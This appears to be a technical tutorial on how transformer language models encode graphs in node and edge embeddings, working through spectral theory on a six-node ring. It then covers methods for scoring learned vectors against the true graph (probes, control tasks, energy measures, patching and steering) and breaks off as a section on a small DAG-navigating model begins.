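# How transformer language models represent graphs: reading node and edge embeddings and checking them against the true graph

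## Graphs, embeddings and the two ways a transformer can learn a graph

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. A railway map is a graph of stations connected by track, and a family tree is a graph of people connected by parentage. Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, often learn from data that reflects a graph, such as statements about who is whose parent or lists of the stations along a route. A transformer represents each item as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers who compare these vectors have repeatedly found that neighbouring nodes have vectors that lie close together, and sometimes that a plot of the vectors reproduces the graph's whole layout.

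Training adjusts a model only to predict the next item correctly, not to arrange its vectors into a map of the graph, and a lookup table of edges would be enough for that. So when the vectors do form a map, we have to ask where it came from and whether the model's predictions depend on it at all.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In small models built for graph experiments, each node usually has its own token. The model first replaces each token with its row in the token table, or embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them.

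The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position in the text the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the original table row plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The attention part of each layer moves information between positions. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted sum of the linearly transformed vectors there, and adds that sum to the vector at the current position. The rest of the layer, a feed-forward block, transforms the vector at each position separately.

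Many authors use "embedding" for both a row of the token table and the residual stream at a later layer. Elhage and colleagues dislike the second use because a vector deep in the network often contains information about tokens other than its own. This matters for graphs because the layer-20 vector for "apple" may partly encode the word just before it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for these steps. Next-token training makes small changes to all the weights, including the table rows, to raise the probability of the token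 that actually came next.

A transformer with no layers has only a token embedding table and an unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it can do is approximate a bigram table, which gives the probability of each next token given the current one. If the training data are the edges of a graph, that table is a list of the graph's edges.

### The graph as a matrix

The hop distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, and each entry is 1 if an edge joins the row's node to the column's node and 0 otherwise. An entry therefore shows whether two nodes are one hop apart or more, but not how many hops apart they are if it is more than one.

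A second matrix, the graph Laplacian, is L = D − A, where D has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) proves that if each node u has a number x(u), then xᵀLx equals the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends. A small value means that the numbers change little from a node to its neighbours.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector of L with length 1, the eigenvalue equals that sum of squared differences. The eigenvalues therefore rank the eigenvectors from slow to fast, where slow means that the values change little across edges. The slowest eigenvector always has eigenvalue 0 and gives every node the same number, so it can't be used to tell nodes apart. A spectral embedding skips it and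 uses the next few eigenvectors as coordinates. A node's entry in the first of these is its horizontal position, its entry in the second is its vertical position, and so on.

Some papers refer to the "top" eigenvectors of A or −L, while others refer to the lowest eigenvectors of L. These are the same vectors when every node in the graph has the same number of edges.

### A ring of six nodes

In a ring of six nodes numbered 0 to 5, each node is joined to the next, and 5 is joined back to 0. *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications* (Spielman, 2004) gives the Laplacian eigenvectors of a ring of n nodes as cos(2πku/n) and sin(2πku/n), with eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), where u is the node number and k is the number of full waves that fit around the ring. For six nodes, this gives the following.

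| Pattern | Values at nodes 0 to 5 | Eigenvalue of A | Eigenvalue of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One wave (cosine; the sine is its partner) | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Two waves (cosine; the sine is its partner) | 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 | 3, 3 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −2 | 4 |

The entries are easy to check by hand. Rajaraman (2012) shows in *Network Algorithms and Analysis* that a pattern v is an eigenvector of the ring's Laplacian with eigenvalue λ if, at every node, the two neighbours' values add up to (2 − λ) times the node's own value. In the one-wave cosine, node 0 has the value 1 and its neighbours have 0.5 each. The neighbours' values add up to 1, so λ is 1.

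The spectral embedding uses the one-wave pair, which places node u at (cos 60u°, sin 60u°), so the six nodes form a regular hexagon on a circle. The dot product of two vectors, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how closely their directions match. It is 0.5 for nodes one hop apart, −0.5 for two hops and −1 for three. The corresponding entries in the adjacency matrix are 1, 0 and 0. The embedding therefore puts all the hop distances in order, even though its coordinates come from the adjacency matrix, which contains only direct links.

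How can that be, if the only input is the list of edges? The distances were in A all along, and other patterns cancelled them out. Any symmetric matrix is a sum of contributions from its eigenvectors, each weighted by its eigenvalue. For the ring, the contributions to an entry of A depend only on how many hops separate the two nodes:

| Contribution (before dividing by 6) | 0 hops | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
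|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One wave | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Two waves | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Alternating | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Entry of A (total divided by 6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The one-wave row falls steadily with distance. The faster patterns sharpen this slope into a spike at one hop and zeros beyond it. Removing them and the constant leaves the values 2, 1, −1, −2, which are twice the circle's dot products. Keeping only the slow eigenvectors acts like a blur, spreading information from each edge to nodes well beyond its ends.

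Counting walks gives the same result. Suppose a walker takes two steps on the ring and may stand still on either of them, which amounts to giving every node an edge to itself. The number of ways to reach a given node zero, one, two or three hops from the start is 3, 2, 1 and 0, so two rounds of local moves already give a count that falls by one with every hop. The self-edges raise every eigenvalue of A by 1, to 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1, and taking two steps squares them, to 9, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 1. The slow pair now has the largest eigenvalue after that of the constant eigenvector.

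Without self-edges in that calculation, the alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of −2, which makes it as strong as the constant pattern and stronger than the circle. It places each node on the opposite side from both its neighbours and on the same side as the nodes two hops away. A regular ring plotted along that direction looks like a zigzag, so a researcher who expects neighbours to lie close together could easily conclude that the vectors don't encode a graph.

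### Associative and geometric memory

A model that has memorised a graph could store it in either of two quite different ways, defined in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026). Here, Φ(u) is the vector of node u, and f(u)[v] is the logit the model gives to v as the next token when the input is u.

In associative memory,

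f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

The node vectors are arbitrary, for instance random or all at right angles to one another, and the edges are stored in a separate matrix W, the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b). If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, only the edge from u to v, if there is one, contributes to the logit for that pair. On the ring, the logits are 1 for nodes one hop apart and 0 for nodes two or three hops apart, so W is the adjacency matrix written in the basis of the node vectors. The vectors themselves contain no information about the graph, so the predictions don't change if the vectors are shuffled among the nodes and W is rebuilt to match.

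In geometric memory the matrix disappears:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Now the arrangement of the vectors has to encode the edges, and it also encodes relations between nodes that share no edge. With the circle as Φ, nodes 0 and 3 get a logit of −1 and nodes 0 and 2 get −0.5, though neither pair ever occurs together in the training data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues count this as new information that the model has put together from many separate examples. A task that would take several lookups in an associative memory, such as finding which of two nodes is nearer to a third, takes a single comparison here.

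The simple formula fails on the circle because a node's dot product with itself is 1, higher than with either neighbour, so the model would predict that node 0 follows node 0. The alternating pattern fixes this by adding a third coordinate to each node, +1 or −1 in turn around the ring, with a weight of −0.5 in the dot product. The logits at zero, one, two and three hops change from 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 to 0.5, 1, −1, −0.5, so the neighbours now score highest. However, nodes three hops away also score above nodes two hops away, so the logits no longer rank the nodes by distance.

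Noroozizadeh and colleagues still class this storage as geometric because the circle remains in the first two coordinates, where a suitable probe (a simple function fitted to the vectors) can find it. They saw zigzags mainly in models with several layers or with separate tables for input and output. A model that uses one table for both, with nothing between input and output, cannot produce the negative weight. The zigzags usually disappeared when they added self-edges to the training data, which removes the need for the repair.

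Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that both formulas are oversimplified. A real transformer has many layers and may well mix the two kinds of storage, and it is not clear how to separate them in a given network. The structured vectors may also appear at a later layer rather than in the token table.

### Graphs in the weights and graphs in the prompt

The graph so far has been an in-weights graph, a fixed graph that the model learns during training. Its edges recur throughout training, each update can adjust the rows of the embedding table slightly, and by the end each node has one settled row. An in-context graph appears only in the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a large pretrained model long sequences of ordinary words in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on an invented grid. The weights do not change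 while a model processes a prompt, so the table row for "apple" is the same whatever the grid. Any trace of the grid has to come from attention moving information between positions, and it appears in later-layer vectors that differ from one occurrence of a word to the next.

These are best treated as separate phenomena, although their plots can look alike. The best evidence comes from *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, in which Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on the same task in both forms. The task was to pick which of two images ranks higher in an order of seven, A to G, which is a chain graph. In both forms, the models were trained only on pairs next to each other in the order and tested on pairs further apart.

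When the model learned one fixed order in its weights, it got distant pairs right more often than chance, and it did better the further apart they were. Geerts and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the final layer. The pairs lay along the leading direction according to their signed distance in the order. When each prompt gave a new order, the model handled adjacent pairs well but failed on distant ones, except those that included A or G, the two ends. Its vectors were not arranged by distance. It had learned to find the queried pair in the prompt and copy the answer, which depends on what researchers call an induction circuit.

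Models can still form maps in context. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in the training questions, the in-context model learned to answer them, and when they first trained it on linear regression problems, the arrangement by distance also appeared. How a model handles a graph in its prompt seems to depend heavily on its earlier training, which is much harder to characterise for a large language model than for a two-layer network. A result about memorised graphs is therefore only a hypothesis about prompted graphs until it is tested on them, and vice versa. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also call for keeping the two cases separate, and add that the literature rarely distinguishes them explicitly.

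### Present, not a by-product, used

Suppose a researcher extracts six vectors from a model that handles the ring well and finds that they lie on a circle. The researcher could then make any of three claims, and papers are not always clear about which one they make.

The weakest claim is that the structure is present, meaning that distances between the vectors match hop distances better than chance. This can be false even for a model that has learned its task. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained transformers that memorised rings perfectly but whose vectors did not form a circle.

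A stronger claim is that the structure is not a by-product of some simpler operation, and the ring shows how easily such a by-product can arise. If each of the six nodes starts as a unit vector at right angles to the others, and we add to each vector the average of its two neighbours' starting vectors, the dot products at zero, one, two and three hops become 1.5, 1, 0.25 and 0. The first two principal components then place the nodes on a circle and account for 90 per cent of the variance. One step of local averaging produces this circle without any learning of the ring as a whole. Attention heads that copy information from the previous token do something close to this averaging whenever the prompt is a walk along a graph's edges, and the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the grid found by Park and colleagues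 arises in this way.

The most important claim for explaining a model is that it uses the structure, meaning that its predictions depend on it. Measuring the vectors can't establish this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that work between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in model activations, but warns that what this implies still needs careful thought. To test whether the model uses the structure, a researcher has to alter the vectors and see whether the predictions change as the map implies they should.

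Averaging may arrange the vectors in a circle merely as a by-product, but later layers may still use that circle in their computations. For graphs in the prompt, *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) concludes that copying and a representation of the graph's structure probably operate in parallel, and that both contribute to the final prediction.

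## Extracting the embeddings and scoring them against the true graph

A transformer holds several vectors for every node, so a researcher comparing them with a graph first has to choose which ones to use, and then how to score the match. The score means little until we know its value for vectors unrelated to the graph and for vectors that match it perfectly.

### One vector per node

The simplest source of node embeddings is the token embedding table. If each node has its own token, its vector is that token's row, which can be read without running the model. This suits graphs that the model learned in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the geometry of their small models in this table. If the model has separate input and output tables, both are worth checking. Large models often split a word into several tokens, and most researchers then average the tokens' vectors. *Probing Syntax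 in Large Language Models* (2025) does this.

The alternative is to run the model and record the residual stream at the node's position after a chosen layer. In their main experiments, Reddy and colleagues gave the model a single node as input, so each node had one vector per layer, and they scored every layer. Scoring many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result, because even meaningless vectors will match the graph fairly well at one layer out of thirty. Any comparison with random vectors should therefore also use their best score across the same number of layers.

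In a long prompt a node occurs many times, with a different activation each time. Researchers usually take the class-mean activation,

h̄(u) = average of h(t) over all recent positions t where the token is u.

Park and colleagues averaged each node's activations over the last 50 tokens before the point of interest. The window has to be recent because the activations change as the prompt grows. A walk of 50 steps can miss some nodes, so they ran a batch of prompts, one starting at each node.

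Averaging removes differences between occurrences, but it can also create structure. If an attention head copies in the previous word's vector, a single activation contains the vector of only one of the node's neighbours. Over many occurrences, each neighbour appears as the previous word, so the class mean contains the average of all their vectors. This local averaging puts the six-node ring on a circle.

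How often a node occurs also affects the shape of the recovered graph. Park and colleagues' grids came out wider in the middle than at the border, which they attributed to the random walk visiting the inner nodes more often.

### Vectors for edges

In most experiments an edge has no token of its own, so researchers build its vector from its two end nodes, usually as the difference h(v) − h(u). *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) calls such a vector for a pair of words an "edge embedding". The length of the difference vector is the distance between the nodes, which is the same from u to v as from v to u. A score that uses only distances therefore cannot recover which way an edge points or what type of relation it represents. The direction of the difference vector can carry both, and the Polar Probe, proposed in that paper, reads them from it.

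If the prompt lists the edges one by one, we can instead record a separate activation for each edge, at the last token of its entry. These activations should be compared with the line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The line graph of a ring is another ring of the same size.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean of the node vectors, then finds the directions in which they vary most, each at right angles to the ones before. The standard plot in this field shows the first two components.

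Park and colleagues prove a theorem about when this picture will show the graph. The theorem uses the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum over all edges of the squared distance between the two ends. Any set of node vectors can be split into patterns over the nodes, each with a strength σ, and the total energy is the sum of each pattern's energy times its σ². If each strength has a different minimum value, the energy is lowest when every strength is at its minimum and the strongest patterns are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is constant across the nodes, and PCA removes it by subtracting the mean. The leading components then give the spectral embedding.

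The theorem shows that low energy leads to the picture, but not the converse, so a good picture doesn't establish low energy. If the graph has several disconnected pieces, the picture isn't useful, because the leading components then show only which piece each node belongs to.

The graph may also appear in later components. When Park and colleagues used the days of the week as the nodes of a new ring, the ordinary weekday circle took up the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Looking beyond the first two is reasonable, but a researcher who tries many pairs of components until one looks like a ring has to run the same search on random vectors for comparison.

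### Fitted distance probes

PCA finds the directions with the most variance, and the graph may occupy directions with little. A fitted probe searches for them using the known graph. The best-known example comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for parse trees in the vectors of ELMo and BERT, two early language models. A parse tree is a graph whose nodes are the words of a sentence, with edges from each word to the words that depend on it. Their probe is a single matrix B, which defines a squared distance between two words:

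d_B(u, v) = ‖B(h(u) − h(v))‖².

They chose B to minimise the absolute difference between d_B(u, v) and the number of edges between u and v in the tree, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. A second probe of the same kind fits the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree, which recovers the direction of the edges.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, explains that squared distances worked better in practice than unsquared ones. They also suit trees. If each edge is assigned a unit vector at right angles to all the others, and each node's vector is the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root, then the squared distance between two nodes equals the number of edges on the path between them.

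Researchers turn the fitted distances back into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the usual method, Prim's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the shortest link between the tree built so far and a word outside it. Hewitt and Manning found good trees for ELMo and BERT but not for simple baselines, such as word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. The overall method has changed little since then. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) standardises the activations and then fits a B with 64 rows for each layer.

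On one small fixed graph, this probe can fit perfectly even if the node vectors are random. Six vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a matrix B can map them to any six points. It could map the nodes of the ring to six corners of a cube, where the squared distances between nodes one, two and three hops apart are 1, 2 and 3. Hewitt and Manning avoided this problem by fitting B on some sentences and testing it on others. With a single graph, the equivalent is to fit B on some of the nodes and test it on distances between the rest.

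### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. For a task such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, they gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe could only do by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Popular probes on ELMo were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but much less selective, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which layer holds the information.

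A researcher can easily make a control task for a graph by shuffling the names of the nodes, then fit a new B to the shuffled hop distances and compare the two fits. For six independent vectors, both fits are perfect, so the selectivity is zero.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving every word a fixed random label creates an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation, whereas in real language "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due entirely to the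 probe rather than the vectors.

This objection is serious for graphs because a node's vector nearly always identifies the node, which is all a probe needs to look up a random label. A control task therefore shows how much a probe can memorise, but we still need held-out nodes to test whether it has learned a rule that generalises.

It also matters which differences the shuffling preserves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from one step of a model's reasoning would help when patched into another run. Activations from earlier steps helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The paper therefore used a control that shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat it. On a grid, the number of neighbours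 is a similar confound, because corner nodes occur less often in a walk than inner ones. Shuffling names only among nodes with the same number of neighbours preserves that difference.

### Scores from distances and neighbours

The most common score is the Spearman correlation, which ranks all pairs of nodes by hop distance and again by the distance between their vectors, then correlates the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the order matters, so scaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change the score.

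R² measures how well a straight line fits the relation between hop distance and vector distance. Even a perfect map can have an R² below 1. On the six-node circle, the vector distances at one, two and three hops are 1, 1.73 and 2, because cutting across a circle is shorter than going around it. This gives an R² of 0.93.

Distortion is the largest ratio of vector distance to hop distance among all pairs of nodes, divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a perfectly scaled copy and 1.5 for the six-node circle. It depends on only two pairs, so it is sensitive to outliers. On small-world graphs (local links plus a few random shortcuts) with 150 nodes, Reddy and colleagues measured an average distortion of 37 with a standard deviation of 47, although the rank correlation was stable.

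All these scores depend on how the researcher defines hop distance. If edges have directions, the route from u to v can be longer than the route back, and no distance between vectors can match both. In a directed star graph, which has one hub and many leaves, all pairs connected by a path may be one hop apart. The Spearman correlation is then undefined because the hop distances are all equal.

Neighbour recall is the share of a node's k neighbours in the graph that are among the k vectors nearest to its own, so it doesn't measure long distances. Random vectors give an average of k/(n − 1) for a graph of n nodes, or 0.4 on the six-node ring. Reddy and colleagues report a recall above 0.99, but they computed it from the model's output logits. It therefore confirms that the model memorised the edges but doesn't show where the vectors lie. Their measures for the vectors include the separation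 ratio, which is the average distance to neighbours divided by the average distance to other nodes. A value near 1 means no local structure.

In edge reconstruction, the researcher builds a whole graph from the vectors and compares it with the true graph edge by edge. A minimum spanning tree is suitable only if the true graph is a tree, since it always leaves out at least one edge of a ring. For other graphs, the researcher can join the closest pairs of nodes until the number of edges matches the true graph.

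### Heatmaps, eigenvectors and the geometric margin

A cosine heatmap uses colour to show the cosine similarity of every pair of nodes, which is the dot product of their vectors after each is scaled to length 1. If the nodes are listed in graph order and similarity fades gradually with hop distance, Noroozizadeh and colleagues take this as confirmation of a global arrangement. A heatmap in which only direct neighbours have high similarity is harder to interpret. The vectors may contain all the Laplacian eigenvectors at strengths that cancel at longer distances, as they do in the adjacency matrix. In that case, a probe can still find the large-scale map. A large component shared by all the vectors can also push every cosine close to 1, so it helps to subtract the mean vector first.

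Projecting the vectors onto the graph's eigenvectors separates these cases. If V is the matrix with one row per node and e is an eigenvector of length 1, then ‖Vᵀe‖ is the strength of that eigenvector's pattern in the vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave out the constant pattern and plot the other strengths relative to that of the slowest remaining pattern. Random vectors have roughly equal strength in every pattern, while a global map has most of its strength in the slow ones. A zigzag appears as a large strength in the fastest pattern. When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, as the one-wave cosine and sine do on a ring, only their combined strength is meaningful because their individual directions are arbitrary.

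The geometric margin tests whether the arrangement of the vectors is enough to predict the edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used it on a small network with one matrix W between the input and output tables. They found the main directions of the node vectors and deleted every part of W that connects one direction to another, leaving just one weight for each direction. This prevents W from acting as a lookup table. The margin is then

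min over nodes u of (lowest logit of a neighbour of u − highest logit of a non-neighbour of u).

On the six-node ring, the circle alone has a margin of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and adding the alternating coordinate with its negative weight raises the margin to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the margin is positive, the vectors encode the edges without a lookup table. A negative margin doesn't rule this out, because different weights on the same directions might have given a positive one. The method has no obvious equivalent for a large transformer, which has no single matrix to trim.

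### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy to follow how a graph forms as the prompt grows:

E = sum over edges (u, v) of ‖h(u) − h(v)‖².

(Their formula counts each edge twice, which doubles the value.) Low energy means that neighbours lie close together. But if all the nodes collapse onto a single point, every distance is zero and so is the energy, so vectors that contain no information about the graph get the best possible score. Shrinking the vectors also lowers the energy: dividing them all by 10 divides it by 100 and leaves the shape unchanged.

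Park and colleagues point out that the nodes remained distinct in the plots and that the model predicted well, which rules out a full collapse. They also repeated the measurement after centring the vectors and dividing by their standard deviation, and the curves looked similar but noisier, especially for rings.

*Belief or Circuitry?* uses a normalised energy, which divides by the overall spread of the vectors:

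E_norm = E / (sum over nodes u of deg(u) · ‖h(u) − m‖²).

Here deg(u) is the number of edges at u, and m is the mean vector, weighted by degree. Scaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change the score. If they all collapse to a single point, the score is 0/0, which is undefined rather than perfect.

No source cited here gives reference values for judging whether a score on the six-node ring is low, but they follow from the Laplacian eigenvalues. Every node has two edges, so E_norm for a single eigenvector is half its eigenvalue. The circle has an eigenvalue of 1 and the lowest possible score, 0.5. The alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of 4 and the highest score, 2. Random vectors spread evenly over the five non-constant patterns, whose eigenvalues (1, 1, 3, 3 and 4) average 2.4, so their expected score is 1.2.

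The expected score of random vectors and the minimum possible score both depend on the graph. For a ring of n nodes, they are n/(n − 1) and 1 − cos(2π/n). With 16 nodes these are 1.07 and 0.08, so a score of 0.5 is far from the minimum, even though it is the best possible score for a ring of 6 nodes.

A minimum score doesn't guarantee a complete map either. If we keep only the cosine coordinate of the circle, the ring collapses onto a line and nodes 1 and 5 land on the same point, but the score is still 0.5.

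### Local and global geometry

Embeddings can place neighbours close together without encoding longer distances. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give the example of a path whose nodes have the vectors (1,1,0,0,…), (0,1,1,0,…), (0,0,1,1,…) and so on. Each node shares a 1 with the next, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.5. All other pairs have a cosine of 0, whether they are two hops apart or fifty. This is a local geometry, whereas in a global geometry the similarity keeps changing with distance.

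The same thing happens on a ring if each edge has its own coordinate and each node's vector has a 1 for each of its two edges. PCA draws these vectors as a perfect circle, even though every node is equally far from all its non-neighbours. This is because PCA picks the directions of greatest variance, and neighbours that share a coordinate reinforce each other most in patterns that change slowly around the ring. The vectors encode only local links, which PCA chains together into a circle. UMAP, another popular way to draw high-dimensional data, has the same problem to a greater degree, because it links each point to its nearest neighbours and then finds a flat layout that keeps linked points together.

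One warning sign is a low share of variance in the plot. For the local vectors, the circle accounts for 75 per cent of the variance on a ring of six nodes but only 7 per cent on a ring of 60, although the two plots look equally clean.

The table below gives scores, calculated directly from the definitions, for several sets of vectors on the six-node ring. The vectors in the "neighbour average" row come from one round of local averaging, starting from unit vectors at right angles to one another.

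| Vectors | Spearman | Neighbour recall | Distortion | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour average | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Local geometry | 0.91 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Random (expected; distortion for many dimensions) | 0 | 0.4 | about 3 | 1.2 |
| Circle plus alternating coordinate | 0.11 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| Alternating pattern alone | −0.30 | 0 | infinite | 2 |

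The circle with an alternating coordinate scores no better than random, even though two of its three coordinates form a perfect map. Projecting onto the eigenvectors would reveal that map. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a single round of neighbour averaging scores almost the same as the ideal circle. The 0.6 in the table comes from token co-occurrence alone, although *Belief or Circuitry?* describes low normalised energy as a sign that the model has gone beyond co-occurrence.

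A larger graph makes these cases easier to tell apart. On a ring of 60 nodes, the Spearman correlation of the local vectors drops from 0.91 to 0.31. Leaving out the close pairs is a more direct test. One round of neighbour averaging affects only nodes up to two hops apart, and all pairs farther apart have equal vector distances. If vector distance still rises with hop distance among pairs at least three hops apart, one round of averaging can't explain this, although several rounds might. The six-node ring is too small for this test because no two nodes are more than three hops apart.

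### What to compare the scores with

The most useful null comparison, which shows what scores look like when there is nothing to find, is to shuffle the node labels. The researcher keeps the vectors fixed, reassigns the labels at random many times, and checks whether the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. This is better than the standard significance test for a correlation, which treats every pair of nodes as a separate observation. Six nodes form 15 pairs, but moving one node changes five of them. With six nodes on a ring, even a perfect circle can't reach a p-value below 1/60 in the shuffle test, because there are only 60 different ways to arrange the labels.

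A noise baseline comes from repeating the whole procedure, including any search over layers or components, on random vectors with the same number of dimensions and the same lengths as the embeddings. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are all almost equally far apart, so tiny differences in distance decide their ranks.

An untrained model with the same architecture is most useful as a baseline when the graph is in the prompt. Its attention layers already mix the vectors of nearby tokens, and in a walk along a graph, nearby tokens represent nearby nodes. Any structure in its activations comes from the architecture and the prompt. For a graph learned in training, this baseline adds little to the comparison with random vectors, because the untrained model's token embeddings are also random.

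All three comparisons test only whether the structure is present. Neighbour averaging easily outperforms all three. To test whether the structure is more than a by-product of a simple operation like this, the researcher has to apply the suspected operation to unrelated vectors and score the result in the same way.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Interventions test whether the model uses the structure. Ablation removes a component's output, often by setting it to zero or to its average. If accuracy drops, the model needed that component, but we don't know what for. An attention head that copies previous words may supply the predictions and produce the map as a side effect, so ablating it would destroy both. If accuracy doesn't drop, other components may have compensated. A more focused ablation removes only the directions that contain the map and compares the drop in accuracy with the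 drop from removing other directions with the same variance.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *Belief or Circuitry?* pairs a "clean" prompt from one graph with a "corrupt" prompt from another, both ending at the same node. The measure Δ is the average logit of that node's neighbours in the clean graph minus the average logit of its neighbours in the corrupt graph. After copying the last position's activation from the clean run into the corrupt run, the effect is

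(Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupt).

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully transferred the clean graph's preference. A high value shows that the activation carries information that affects the prediction. However, the patch transfers the whole vector, which may include a next word that the model has already copied from the prompt. After the final layer, the value has to be 1 because that activation alone determines the logits, so high values in late layers are weak evidence for a map. The paper therefore also separately examines edges that never occurred in the corrupt prompt.

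Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. In the same paper, that vector is the average activation in grid prompts minus the average in ring prompts, multiplied by an adjustable strength. One control is a random vector of the same length, and another is a vector computed the same way after shuffling the grid and ring labels. If only the real vector shifts the predictions, the effect depends on its direction and not just its size. But a direction that distinguishes grids from rings may contain no information about where each node lies. Successful steering also shows only that the model can respond to that direction, and a large added vector may produce an activation that never occurs in normal use.

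Park and colleagues came closer to testing the map itself. They changed the first two principal components of the current node's activation to match those of another node, left everything else unchanged, and checked whether the model now predicted the other node's neighbours. They compared this with no intervention and with a random vector. They describe the method as rudimentary. Another difficulty is that two coordinates are enough to identify each node, so a model that used them only as a label for looking up neighbours would respond in the same way. Moving a node to an empty spot on the map would be more informative, because a lookup has no entry for that spot, while a model that uses distances should tend to predict the nodes closest to it.

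### An order for the checks

1. Confirm from the output logits that the model knows the edges, and settle whether hop distance should follow their directions.
2. Choose the vectors, layer and window in advance, or repeat the same search in every null comparison.
3. Plot the principal components and a cosine heatmap to get ideas, and note how much variance the plot covers.
4. Project the vectors onto the graph's eigenvectors. If there is a strong zigzag, score the slow directions separately.
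5. Compute the Spearman correlation, neighbour recall and normalised energy, and work out the best possible and random values for this particular graph.
6. Compare the scores with shuffled labels, random vectors and an untrained model. If the researcher fitted a probe, add a control task and held-out nodes.
7. Repeat the correlation without the close pairs, and score the output of neighbour averaging or whatever other simple operation could have produced the structure.
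8. Alter the map and nothing else, predict in advance which nodes should become more likely, and compare the result with equally large changes in other directions.

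## A small model that navigates a fixed graph by comparing node vectors

One way to test whether a model relies on its node vectors is to extract them, apply a simple rule to them, and check whether the rule behaves like the model. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to do this, using a transformer so small that its computation nearly reduces to one line of arithmetic. The model finds routes through a single graph that it has learned in its weights.

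### The graph and the training data

The graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that every edge has a direction and no path returns to a node it has left. Khona and colleagues put 200 nodes in a fixed order and drew an edge from each node to each later one with probability 0.05, which gives about 1,000 edges. Because a path can't go back, one wrong turn can make the goal unreachable.

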